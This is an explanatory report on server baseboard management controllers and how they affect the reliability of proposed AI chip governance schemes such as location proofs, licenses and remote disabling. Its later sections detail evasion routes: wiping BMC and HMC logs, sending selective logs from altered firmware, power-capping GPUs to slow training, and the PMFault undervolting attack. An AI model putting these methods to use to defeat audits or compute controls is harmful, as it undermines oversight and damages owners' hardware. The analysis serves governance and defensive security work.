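# Baseboard management controllers and the security of AI chip governance

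## What is a baseboard management controller?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators manage the server remotely. It works separately from the host, which is the server's main processor and operating system. The NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, says BMCs are common in server-class computers and that their capabilities persist even after the server shuts down. CISA (2023), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, counts them among a computer's "trusted components".

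AI chips sit in servers that have a baseboard management controller (BMC). Several proposals for governing AI would have the chip itself prove its location or enforce limits on its use. The BMC, which most users of the server never see, can cut the chip's power, read its sensors and deliver new firmware to it, so the reliability of such a proof or limit depends partly on the BMC.

Servers have this second computer because remote-login software runs on the main operating system and stops working when that system crashes. Without a BMC, somebody would then have to walk to the machine with a keyboard and a screen, and a data center may hold thousands of servers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that administrators of very large or physically inaccessible sites depend on BMCs to monitor hardware, change its settings and recover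 failed machines. Engineers call this out-of-band management because the commands travel over the BMC's own connections, without involving the host.

### A separate machine on standby power

In *Lights Out*, a 2026 conference talk on BMC security, Moore describes the BMC as a server attached to a server. The BMC has its own processor, memory, flash storage and list of user accounts, and usually its own copy of Linux (HPE's iLO 4 runs a different, real-time operating system). Its hardware is modest compared with the server's. Supermicro, a large server maker, uses a BMC chip called the AST2600 on its recent boards, with two low-power ARM cores, memory it lists as "4G DDR4" and a one-gigabit network connection. An eight-GPU AI server may have two terabytes of main memory and draw more than 14 kilowatts.

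Unlike the host, the BMC runs on a small standby circuit that has power whenever the server is plugged in. It therefore starts before the host and keeps running after the host is switched off, stopping only when mains power is cut. On the DGX B300, an AI server that NVIDIA sells under its own name, the power button flashes green slowly when the BMC has booted and the rest of the machine is on standby. The server has twelve power supplies and needs at least three to boot; with fewer, only the BMC runs.

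The BMC also needs a network connection. Some servers give it a dedicated socket, which lets the owner put all the BMCs on a separate, closely guarded network. On others it shares a socket with the host, so management and host traffic use the same cable and are subject to the same access rules, written for the server. The board's designer decides which arrangements are possible, but Moore points out that on many products a single management command switches between them. Keeping BMCs on a guarded network therefore depends partly on how they are configured.

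### Bringing a dead server back

Cisco's (2026) instructions for a routine job on the UCS C880A M8, a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, show what this access allows. The steps are roughly as follows.

The administrator opens a browser on her own computer, goes to the BMC's address and signs in with a BMC account, which is separate from any account on the server's operating system. A dashboard shows the server's model, its health, the number of GPUs and whether the host is on. She then gives the BMC the location of a disk image on a network file server. The image is a single file with the whole contents of an installation disc. When she presses a play button, the BMC presents that file to the host as if someone had plugged in a CD drive.

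Next she opens the remote console, a window that shows what a monitor attached to the server would show and sends her keystrokes to the server. It shows "Powered Off", so she selects "On". The host's processors start and run their own start-up code (the BIOS), whose messages scroll past in the window. She presses F7 for the boot menu, picks the virtual CD and watches the Ubuntu installer appear. She chooses a disk, sets a password and waits, as she would on a laptop. When the installation finishes, the installer ejects the virtual CD, the server restarts from its own drive, and a login prompt appears.

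Anyone whose login the baseboard management controller (BMC) accepts can replace a machine's operating system without touching the machine, even if the old operating system is broken or missing.

### The connections between BMC and host

Several electrical links join the two computers, and power over them runs both ways. Moore sorts them by direction:

| Connection | Who gains power over whom | What it allows |
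|---|---|---|
| System interface (KCS or eSPI) | Host over BMC | Adding BMC accounts, setting passwords, updating BMC firmware |
| HPE's internal mailbox | Host over BMC | Full administration without a BMC login |
| Bridges inside older ASPEED chips | Host over BMC | Reading and writing all of the BMC's memory |
| Virtual USB devices and start-up volumes | BMC over host | Typing at the console, supplying the code the host boots |
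| PCIe memory access | BMC over host | Reading and writing part of the host's memory |

Not every server has all five. The bridges are features of two older chip models, and firmware can close them. Researchers demonstrated the memory access in 2019 on particular HPE and Dell controllers. The first and fourth rows are more general, since they describe features that administrators use every day. As an example of the first, a program with full rights on the host can create a BMC administrator account on OpenBMC, a widely used BMC firmware, without knowing any BMC password. Someone who takes over the operating system may therefore gain control of the BMC as well.

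Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the host's disk removes only what an intruder left on that disk. The BMC's firmware, settings and accounts are on a separate flash chip, so any account or code the intruder has added to the BMC survives. To clean the BMC, the owner has to replace its firmware, but the BMC ordinarily carries out that update itself and reports the new version number.

### IPMI and Redfish

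Administrators with thousands of servers do not click through web pages. They send commands from scripts, in one of two standard languages.

The older is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI). It covers the basics, which NVIDIA lists for one of its own BMCs as switching power, reading temperatures and voltages, controlling fans, reaching the host's text console and keeping an event log. IPMI has four user privilege levels, from lowest to highest: Callback, User, Operator and Administrator. These levels restrict less than their names suggest. Moore compared the levels written into vendors' firmware and found that 24 of 25 product entries require only Operator to control the host's power, and 19 of 22 require only Callback to use the host's text console. A given device may enforce stricter levels than those in its firmware code.

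Redfish, the newer standard, comes from the industry body DMTF and works like a web service. Every part of the server has an address, which a client can read to get information or send a short message to change something. To start a server, the client sends the word "On" to the address for resets. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* describes how the same interface handles user accounts, boot order, virtual discs, firmware updates, sensor readings and power caps on the DGX B300. The host can also use the interface, over a private network link inside the chassis.

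Redfish has not fully replaced IPMI. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* lists open ports for both on the DGX B300, a current machine, so weaknesses in IPMI, the older standard, remain relevant to new AI servers.

### Who makes them

A BMC usually combines the work of several companies. One designs the chip, another may write the firmware, and the server maker adapts both to its own board.

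ASPEED, a Taiwanese design firm, had 70 percent of the world market for BMC chips according to the Taipei Times (2024), and DIGITIMES still described it as dominating the sector in March 2026. Its Taiwanese rival Nuvoton expects its BMC business to grow faster in 2027 than in 2026, with cloud providers and startups among the new customers (Liu, 2026). AI is behind much of the demand. A DIGITIMES headline from May 2026 put the number of BMC chips per rack at 120.

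The best-known commercial BMC firmware is MegaRAC, from the American company AMI. NVIDIA's researchers call it widely deployed across the industry, which is vaguer than a market share but probably right. NVIDIA appears to build on it too, since some of the DGX B300's Redfish commands contain AMI's name. The open-source alternative is OpenBMC, which NVIDIA describes as a framework for building a complete Linux image for a BMC. Large server makers also have their own brands, such as Dell's iDRAC and HPE's iLO. Vendors that use the same firmware also share its flaws. When NVIDIA's team found 18 vulnerabilities in AMI's code, AMI had to write the patches and then coordinate the fixes across its customers.

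Seminara and Fernandez (2026), of the market research firm IDC, report that Dell had 10.0 percent of worldwide server revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, Supermicro 9.3 percent, IEIT 4.1 percent, Lenovo 4.0 percent and HPE 3.1 percent. The largest share, 53.2 percent, went to "ODM Direct", the contract manufacturers that sell straight to buyers such as the big cloud companies. Much of the public research on BMC security concerns Dell, HPE and Supermicro machines, which together bring in about 22 percent of revenue. Outsiders know much less about the BMCs in the custom servers that cloud companies order.

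### Inside an eight-GPU server

The DGX B300 has two main trays. The motherboard tray holds two Intel processors and their memory, which make up the host. The BMC is part of this side of the machine and sits on a small replaceable module with its own network socket.

The GPU tray holds the GPU baseboard, a large board with eight B300 GPUs and two NVSwitch chips, which let the GPUs exchange data at high speed. NVIDIA sells this board as HGX to other server makers, who build their own motherboards and choose their own BMCs to go with it. The GPU baseboard also has a management controller, called the HGX management controller (HMC). NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* places the HMC beside the GPUs and NVSwitches in the earlier DGX H100 and H200.

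Two routes therefore lead to a GPU. The host's route is PCIe, the standard high-speed link for expansion devices, which the programs that train and run AI models use. The management route runs from the administrator's network through the BMC and then the HMC to the GPU. To update any part on the GPU tray, an administrator addresses the tray as a single target and sends the whole package to the BMC. Server makers can buy ready-made software for the management route. For example, AMI's *NVIDIA GPGPU Accelerator Pack* (2024) extends a MegaRAC BMC to NVIDIA's GPU boards, including some that have no HMC.

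BMCs also manage individual components within a server and equipment shared across a rack. Each NVIDIA BlueField network card has its own BMC, and a DGX B300 contains two of these cards. The separate switch trays that link the GPUs in a GB200 rack also have BMCs. NVIDIA explains that some cloud companies insist on keeping management apart from the system that controls the network.

### Firmware, signatures and attestation

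All these controllers and chips run firmware, which is software that is stored on a device and starts when the device powers on. A GPU's start-up firmware, the VBIOS, also sets limits such as the chip's maximum power.

Because firmware can be replaced, a device needs a way to check that its firmware comes from its maker, usually a digital signature. The maker uses a secret key to compute the signature, a short piece of data, from the firmware file. The device then uses a matching public key to check that the file was signed with the secret key and has not changed since. A valid signature does not show that the firmware is free of flaws. An old version with a known vulnerability, for example, still has a valid signature.

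The root of trust is a piece of hardware that verifies the first firmware to run, so that each stage can then verify the next. Nothing runs earlier to verify the root of trust itself. The DGX B300 has one external root of trust for the BMC and another for the BIOS. Supermicro offers a hardware root of trust only on boards with the newer AST2600 chip, so many older servers in service have none.

Attestation lets a remote party make this check. The device signs a report of its identity and the firmware it is running, using a key that never leaves the hardware, and the remote party verifies the signature. A BMC that relays the report can delay or discard it, but cannot forge one without the key.

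### What "beneath" means

Security writers often say that the BMC sits beneath the operating system. The description fits because the BMC starts before any code runs on the host and can control the power, boot disc and firmware, which the operating system has to take as given.

The BMC does not necessarily control everything above it. The host can send it commands through the system interface, so the two are less strictly layered than floors of a building. Other components can also make their own checks. A BMC can deliver a firmware file to a GPU, but whether the GPU runs that file depends on the GPU's signature check and on where the GPU keeps the key. Where a check is made also matters. Secure Boot, which makes a host reject unsigned start-up code, is also a signature check, yet the NSA lists disabling it among the things an attacker can do from a BMC, because the BMC may be able to change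 the setting that turns it on.

Power is the exception. The BMC can switch the server off whatever firmware the GPU runs and however well the GPU checks it.

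## What do governance schemes for AI chips assume about the server?

Governments can restrict who buys AI chips, but they have few ways of checking where a chip goes after the sale or what its owner runs on it. Several researchers have proposed that the chip itself should supply the evidence or enforce the rule. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, and a study by Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND both set out the idea at length in January 2024. CNAS argued that chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Apple already had many of the necessary parts. They mainly lacked protection against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, which CNAS thought leading firms could add in 18 months to four years.

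All these schemes require someone outside the server, such as a regulator, the chip's maker or an auditor, to get a message to or from the chip. A GPU has no internet connection of its own, so the message has to go through the host or the BMC, and the server's owner runs both.

### Six guarantees and the messages they need

| Guarantee | What the chip does | What it must receive | What it must send out |
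|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of location | Signs a reply to a timed challenge | A fresh challenge from a server at a known place | The signed reply, without delay |
| License | Counts its own work and slows or stops when the allowance runs out | A new signed license before the old one runs out | Nothing, once the issuer knows the chip's ID |
| Record of use | Counts operations or clock cycles and signs the total | A request for the total | The signed total |
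| Workload attestation | Signs a record of the code and data it loads | A challenge from the verifier | The signed record |
| Limit on links | Exchanges data at full speed only with approved chips | A signed list or cap, and proof of identity from other chips | Its own proof of identity |
| Remote disabling | Stops on command, or when permission lapses | The command, or regular permission | In some designs, a random number that the permission must match |

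The usual way to prove a chip's location is to time its replies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes servers at known places, called landmarks, that send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal travels both ways. Readings from several landmarks narrow the area, though detours and congestion on the internet make the estimate less precise. An owner can also delay a reply on purpose, but that only makes the chip look farther away, and the paper suggests that regulators assume a chip is in a forbidden country if the timing cannot rule that out. A stolen signing key would do much more damage, because another device in an approved country could then answer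 in the chip's place.

Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal licensing scheme that could be added to existing chips through a firmware update, provided they have certain common security features. The regulator signs a license, a short file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a fixed amount of work. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot change. It then counts clock cycles until the granted amount is used up, and it rejects old serial numbers so that no license can be used twice. In the RAND version, an unlicensed GPU drops to 1 percent of its performance.

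A license can arrive by any channel, even on a memory stick, so this approach suits sites that keep their machines off the internet. It needs a counter that survives a loss of power. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might time a power cut so that the chip fails to save its latest count, and they suggest a small reserve of charge to give it time to save. They do not say who might cut the power, but on most servers anyone who controls the BMC can do so.

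Records of use rely on similar counters. NVIDIA's H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic over its links, but engineers built those counters for debugging and users can reset them. A trustworthy meter would have to be one the owner could not tamper with. Even then, a signed total covers only one chip, so an owner might report some chips' work and omit the rest.

Workload attestation goes further and covers what the chip was computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes products under development at two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security. Keys inside the CPU and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded first, and a temporary key signs any later code and data. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. This makes a false record hard to produce, but a developer can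 still run other software without recording it. In April 2025, NVIDIA's early version covered only a single server, depended on a protected environment managed by the host's CPU, and was not claimed to resist sophisticated physical tampering.

Limits on the links between chips are meant to restrict how many can work together. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so a chip that can exchange data quickly with only a few others is much less useful for training. One design fixes the group of chips at assembly. Another caps the number of chips each one can exchange data with, and only a regulator can raise the cap. A third would encrypt everything that leaves the chip and control who gets the keys. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this encryption would take about 3 percent of an H100's computing capacity. The chip's links carry 900 billion bytes a second,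 and encrypting each byte takes roughly 75 operations, for a total of about 7 × 10¹³ operations a second out of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ the chip can do.

Owners could try to get around such a limit by sending data through the host's CPU instead of over the direct links, which would be slower. Training methods that need less communication are a bigger threat to such limits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

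A chip can be disabled remotely by sending it a command to stop or by withholding the permission it needs to keep running. An owner who controls the chip's connections can block a command, but blocking a permission only stops their own chip. The detailed designs therefore have the chip stop unless somebody keeps renewing its permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie's later design, spreads thousands of small security blocks over the chip, each of which checks for permission and disables a piece of essential circuitry if there is none. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of these blocks, whereas a firmware lock is a single point of attack.

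Few of these guarantees are ready for use against a determined owner. Ansari rated the feasibility of 20 governance mechanisms and found that locating chips by timing needs engineering but no new research. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost under $1 million over several years. In Ansari's assessment, trustworthy meters, off-switches and licenses that could withstand a state still need research, and chip-level limits on links are speculative.

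### What the proposals say about the BMC

CNAS proposes putting a security module on every high-end AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date and it had a current license, if the rules required one. The module would control what the chip runs, but the server would still supply the chip's power and carry its messages.

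In the RAND study, as Ansari describes it, trust in the H100 starts from keys that the manufacturer fuses into the GPU. The GPU checks that its firmware is signed and issues attestation reports, which a protected environment in the host's CPU verifies. A regulator relying on the result would therefore need to trust the CPU's protections as well as the GPU's, unless it verified the GPU's report directly.

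O'Gara and colleagues come closer to considering the server as a whole. They note that an attacker who cannot breach a chip may still find weaknesses where it connects to other components, and they want designers to examine the whole system as well as its parts. To limit links, they consider using the management software that data centers already have, since it has information on how the machines are connected. They call this perhaps the easiest solution for a "friendly actor" but doubt that anyone could secure such software against cheap tampering. They never mention the BMC, but the same doubt applies to it.

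Petrie and Aarne discuss the baseboard management controller (BMC) mainly as a possible place to put a "guarantee processor". This small computer would watch an AI chip and check its work against agreed rules, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. To save time, a manufacturer could reprogram or replace a part that servers already have. The BMC is one candidate, particularly as a plug-in module that follows the DC-SCM industry standard. Such a module is easy to replace, has little effect on the chip's speed and already has information such as the board's power use. But the chip's working data does not flow through it, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card, which handles the traffic between servers.

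The paper says less about how an ordinary BMC, left in its usual role, could undermine a guarantee. Its background section describes the management network as supporting "physical monitoring" but doesn't mention that the network can switch the machine off or deliver firmware. Its list of attack types includes firmware vulnerabilities, physical tampering and stolen authorization keys. A hostile BMC could fit under the first, but the paper does not treat it separately. If the owner's BMC module is easy for a regulator to replace with a trusted one, the owner can also easily swap it back, unless the enclosure covers the module too.

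Treaty proposals depend less on the chip alone. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, four on-chip verification, five limits on bandwidth or latency, and three licensing through firmware. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that inspectors would also have access to the buildings, with cameras and separate measurements of power and network traffic. As a last resort, the operator would cut power to the whole facility. A false BMC reading matters less there because inspectors can compare it with a meter that the server's owner does not control. Export controls, by contrast, often have to work without inspectors, in countries where the buyer may be hiding the chips.

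### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to write such a guarantee into US law is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The Act was still a proposal in mid-November, when Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed it among three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December.

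The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that leave the country. The definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits", and Commerce would choose among them. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic visits give an owner time to move things before the inspector arrives. The broad definition also matters for the BMC. If Commerce accepted a location program that ran on the host, an exporter could comply without any new function in the chip, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as the server.

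Whether the duty covers whole servers depends on the definition of "covered integrated circuit product". US export rules list advanced chips under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. If the definition includes both categories, companies that export complete servers would have the same duty as companies that export chips. But a duty to secure the product against diversion is different from a duty to secure its BMC. The committee's requirement is about verifying whether somebody has illegally diverted the product, using techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

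The industry disputes that such techniques exist. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America. Still, Foster's account fits the technical literature better than the association's, at least for location by timing. "Feasible" here means only that the method can work on an honest server, not that it can withstand an owner who tries to deceive it.

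### NVIDIA's location software and the dispute over kill switches

NVIDIA has built something of this kind. In December 2025 it announced an optional service that lets customers monitor their GPUs, and Reuters reported that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. It would do so partly by measuring the delay in messages between the chip and NVIDIA's servers, the same principle as the landmarks. Customers install the software themselves. It may help an honest company show that it still has its chips where it said they would be, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

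The service is voluntary partly because NVIDIA had spent that summer denying that it could control chips after selling them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking and American experts' claims that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August that NVIDIA's GPUs have no kill switches and should not have them, because such built-in controls would also help hackers.

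Reber's example, the Clipper chip, is a fair warning about secret access. The NSA developed it in the 1990s with a built-in way for US agencies to listen to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues also cite the chip, and say that worries about privacy and technical flaws kept it from wide use. Supporters of chip governance answer that their designs are different. CNAS says that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor backdoors. A later CNAS paper (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a mechanism that both protects the customer and deters theft.

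That answer deals with secrecy better than with dependence. Even if a license has a published design and a known expiry date, the buyer could be unable to use the chip if a foreign government refuses to renew it. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, and a political one, because many states would not accept a single authority with that power. Some designs would require several governments to agree before a chip received or lost its permission, though nobody has worked out in detail how they would share that authority.

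The debate has been about a remote off switch that the chip's maker or a government would control. Servers already have a remote off switch in the BMC, but whoever administers the machine controls it.

### Four kinds of adversary

How much this matters depends on the attacker. CNAS distinguishes three settings: "minimally adversarial", where attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery; "covertly adversarial", where they spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery; and "openly adversarial", where they no longer care whether they are discovered. For the BMC, it is more useful to classify attackers by the access they start with.

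An outside intruder, such as a criminal or a foreign spy, starts with no access to the server and may want to steal a model or disrupt its training. Petrie and Aarne note that compromising a single device may be enough to steal a model's weights. The server's owner is the victim, so the owner and the regulator both want to keep the intruder out, and ordinary security work on the BMC (patches, strong passwords, a closed management network) helps them both.

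A server's owner starts with nearly everything an attacker would need. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has mostly protected users from others, whereas governance has to account for attacks by the users themselves. A company under domestic regulation would probably cheat quietly and on a limited scale, involving only a few trusted employees, for fear that someone would reveal it. Petrie and Aarne compare this with Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests.

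A server or firmware maker has access before the owner does. It writes the code and usually holds the key that signs updates, so it could plant a weakness that passes every signature check. In a treaty, states may insist on helping design the hardware that will monitor them, which gives them the same opportunity. The owner can also be the firmware maker, as when a cloud company orders custom servers and builds its own BMC firmware from OpenBMC.

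A state with physical access can open the machine. It can employ hundreds of specialists in secret, or thousands if it has openly abandoned an agreement, and it can afford laboratory equipment for imaging and altering chips. Petrie and Aarne think such an attacker could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. A state that can defeat the enclosure on every chip has little need to compromise the BMC, though doing so may be a cheaper way to reach thousands of machines at once.

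The owner is the easiest of these four to overlook in discussions of BMC security, because that field is mostly about keeping strangers out. An owner who wants to evade a rule is already the BMC's lawful administrator. The owner sets its passwords, decides which networks it can reach and can use all its powers over the server through documented commands. None of this requires a break-in or a software flaw, so fixing every known vulnerability in the BMC would not remove these powers.

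A developer who rents servers from a cloud company instead of owning them normally has no login for the BMC. To misuse it, the developer would have to get the company's help or hack in. The cloud company can therefore act as a check on the developer, as long as the company itself wants the rule followed.

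## How much control does the management controller have over a GPU's power and sensors?

An owner trying to get around a rule on AI chips can start with commands in the server's manual. NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray* lists them for the GB200, a rack-sized system with four GPUs in each tray, and the manuals for the eight-GPU DGX B200 and B300 describe many of the same capabilities. Anyone with an administrator login to the BMC can send the commands.

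| What the BMC can do | Effect |
|---|---|
| Shut down gracefully | The operating system closes its programs, then the host turns off |
| Force off | The host loses power at once, whatever it is doing |
| Power cycle | The host turns off and back on |
| Virtual AC cycle (GB200) | Same as pulling out the power cord and putting it back |
| Set the restore policy (GB200) | Decides whether the server starts again after a power failure |
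| Restart the HMC (GB200) | The controller on the GPU side reboots |
| Set GPU power limits | Lowers the most power a GPU may draw |
| Read sensors | Returns each GPU's power, energy use and temperature |
| Clear the event logs (GB200) | Removes every entry from the BMC's or the HMC's log |
| Erase the HMC's storage (GB200) | Permanently deletes everything on it, including the system journal |

Once the host is off, no program is running to give the GPUs work. If the administrator has set the restore policy to "always off", the server also stays off after a power failure until somebody starts it.

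NVIDIA's manuals differ on whether an administrator can restart the HMC. On the GB200, an administrator can do an orderly or forced restart, though NVIDIA warns that a forced one may also restart the host or lose data. On the DGX B200, NVIDIA lists the same restarts as "not supported for security reasons", and the newer B300 manual repeats the note. Neither manual gives the reasons or explains why they would not apply to the GB200.

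### Erasing the record

The BMC and the HMC each keep an event log. An auditor might use these logs to check, for example, whether a server was off during a month when its owner reported no work. On the GB200, the owner can clear each log with a single message, and a third command wipes the storage that holds the HMC's journal.

None of this is a security flaw, but it makes an empty log poor evidence that nothing happened. NVIDIA suggests clearing a log after reviewing or archiving it, to free up space, and a company that sells a used server has good reason to wipe it first. An administrator can also decide what happens when the log is full. In the DGX manuals, NVIDIA's example of changing a BIOS setting includes the value "do not log anymore".

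The DGX machines can stream the events to another computer, and if an auditor runs that computer, the owner cannot erase the copies. But the BMC still controls which events are sent, so one with altered firmware could leave out incriminating events and send the auditor a log that looks complete.

### Three limits on a GPU's power

A power limit is a milder control than the off switch, and data centers use it routinely because they have limited electricity and cooling to share among their machines. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes how the company's DPS software sets and monitors limits on DGX servers by sending commands to their BMCs. It is therefore normal for an owner to change a GPU's limit through the BMC.

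According to NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping*, a GPU's limit has three sources. The VBIOS defines the highest value possible. A user of the host can set a limit with nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool for managing GPUs. The third comes through an out-of-band channel called SMBPBI, which the BMC can use without the host. A controller inside the GPU compares the three and applies the most conservative one:

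effective limit = the lowest of (VBIOS maximum, host limit, out-of-band limit)

In NVIDIA's example for the DGX B200, each GPU's power limit can be set from 200 to 1,000 watts and defaults to 700. When the administrator caps the whole server at 6,000 watts, the GPU's limit falls to 562. The manual does not show how this figure is calculated, but in an example for the older H100 and H200 servers, NVIDIA gives the GPUs 75 percent of the server's budget. The same share would fit here: 6,000 × 0.75 ÷ 8 = 562.5 watts for each of eight GPUs. The remaining quarter would go to the processors, memory and other components. A cap this low can also occur by accident, since a DGX B200 with only two working power supplies has a total budget of 6,000 watts.

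Suppose the VBIOS maximum is 1,000 watts and somebody on the host has set a limit of 700. If the BMC sets a cap of 562, the GPU's limit becomes 562, because that is the lowest of the three. A BMC cap of 900 would change nothing, because the host's 700 is lower. The BMC can remove its own cap, which lets the limit rise back to 700 but no further. The BMC also cannot use a cap to cut off the GPU's power completely. In NVIDIA's example of a failed command, the server rejects a request for 50 watts because it is below the 200-watt minimum.

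If a chip's maker used the VBIOS to limit the chip's power, the BMC's administrator therefore could not raise that limit with a power command. They would have to replace the VBIOS, and whether they could do so depends on the GPU's signature checks. If a regulator instead asked the owner to set a limit through the BMC, the owner could later remove it. The manual describes the host's limit as separate from the BMC's, but whoever controls the BMC can usually change the host's limit too, by starting the host from a disc of their own choosing and running nvidia-smi there with full rights.

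A program on the host can at least detect a power cap. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_enforced_power_limit* documents a function that returns the limit in force "after taking into account all limiters", as a single number in milliwatts. A cloud customer who read 562 watts would know that something had lowered the limit, but not whether the cause was a failed power supply, an operator saving electricity or an intruder.

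### Watts and computing speed

A limit of 562 watts is 20 percent below 700, but the GPU normally loses less than 20 percent of its speed. The reason is in a formula that Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Lightning*, give for the power a circuit uses when it switches:

P ∝ V² × F × C

Here V is the voltage, F is the clock frequency, and C is the circuit's capacitance, which the design fixes. A chip with a slower clock can also run at a lower voltage, so slowing the clock saves power by reducing both F and V.

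If the voltage falls in exact proportion to the frequency, power is proportional to the cube of the frequency. The cube root of 562/700 is about 0.93, so the GPU would lose about 7 percent of its speed. If the voltage cannot fall at all, the GPU would lose the full 20 percent. At the 200-watt minimum, the corresponding losses are 34 and 71 percent. These bounds are rough. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) explains that a GPU's total power also has a static part, which the chip uses whether or not its circuits are switching. Under a tight cap, static power takes up a larger share of the total, so the true loss at 200 watts could be larger.

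The effect of a power cap also depends on the workload. A program that spends most of its time waiting for memory may hardly slow down, and an idle GPU drawing 64 watts, as in NVIDIA's example, is unaffected by any permitted cap. A regulator therefore could not halve a chip's computing by halving its power.

Disrupting a training run is easier. When a large model is trained, the GPUs usually work in step and wait for the slowest one, so capping the power of a few can slow down thousands. The operators would see a slow run but no failed machines.

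### From power limits to wrong answers

Stopping or slowing a chip leaves its results correct. To change the results, an attacker would have to interfere with the voltage.

The circuits in a chip switch more slowly when the voltage is lower, while the clock allows each step a fixed time. If the voltage is too low for the clock speed, a signal arrives late and the chip stores a wrong bit. *Faults That Fortify* models the probability of such a fault as

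P(fault) ≈ e^(−β(V − V_min))

where V_min is the lowest safe voltage and β describes how sensitive the chip is. Every equal step down multiplies the fault rate by the same factor, so a chip can go abruptly from reliable to full of errors. On a GPU the first faults are mostly small errors in arithmetic. With a still lower voltage, they become large enough to spoil the training of a neural network.

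An ordinary power limit should not cause any of this, because the GPU is meant to stay under the limit by setting its voltage and clock speed to compatible values. An attacker needs a way to set the voltage directly.

### PMFault

In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) found such a way on server CPUs. They used a Supermicro X11SSL-CF motherboard with an Intel Xeon E3-1220 v6 CPU and an ASPEED AST2400 as its BMC. On this board, as on others, a separate chip called a voltage regulator supplies the CPU's power. The CPU has its own connection for requesting a voltage from the regulator. The regulator also accepts commands over a second connection, the Power Management Bus (PMBus), which was connected to the BMC by default on this board.

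Several teams had already attacked Intel processors in 2019 and 2020 by using software running on the CPU to lower its voltage. Intel responded by disabling the control they had used. PMFault bypassed this fix because it sent commands from the BMC to the voltage regulator without using that control.

The attacker needed either full rights on the host's operating system or a login for the BMC, but not physical access. Full rights on the host were enough because the host could send power commands through the BMC without a BMC password. Using the BMC mattered because it kept running when the CPU stalled. When Chen and Oswald sent the voltage commands from the CPU instead, the CPU stalled as soon as the change took effect and could not restore its own voltage.

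Chen and Oswald targeted SGX, Intel's form of confidential computing, which sets aside protected areas called enclaves that even the operating system should not be able to read or alter. A program inside an enclave signed data with a private key while the BMC gradually lowered the voltage, until the signature came out wrong. With some kinds of signature, one wrong result is enough to calculate the private key, as cryptographers have known since 1997. The attack therefore worked without the BMC reading the enclave's memory. In 253 tests over 545 minutes, Chen and Oswald caused faults in 194 and recovered the key in 66 (26 percent), or about once every eight minutes.

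Chen and Oswald also raised the voltage. The CPU's specified range ends at 1.52 volts, but they could make the regulator supply 2.84 volts for about a millisecond. Two such pulses destroyed the processor. They repeated this on a second, identical CPU and then stopped "for environmental and financial reasons". They say a likely user of this attack would be, for example, a ransomware gang that threatens to ruin the hardware unless the owner pays.

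On two more Supermicro boards of the same generation, which a third party had lent for remote testing, the researchers lowered the voltage until the systems crashed but did not risk raising it. An ASRock board had a different regulator, and there they managed only to switch off the CPU's supply. A remote power cycle then left the server in an endless boot loop, and somebody had to go and unplug it.

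Supermicro had already closed these routes on a newer board, the X12DPi-NT6, before Chen and Oswald reported the problem. That board's BMC installs only signed firmware and filters out commands meant for the PMBus, and the CPU has no connection to that bus. Supermicro was looking into fixes for the older generation when the paper appeared. Intel checked its server boards and did not find them vulnerable.

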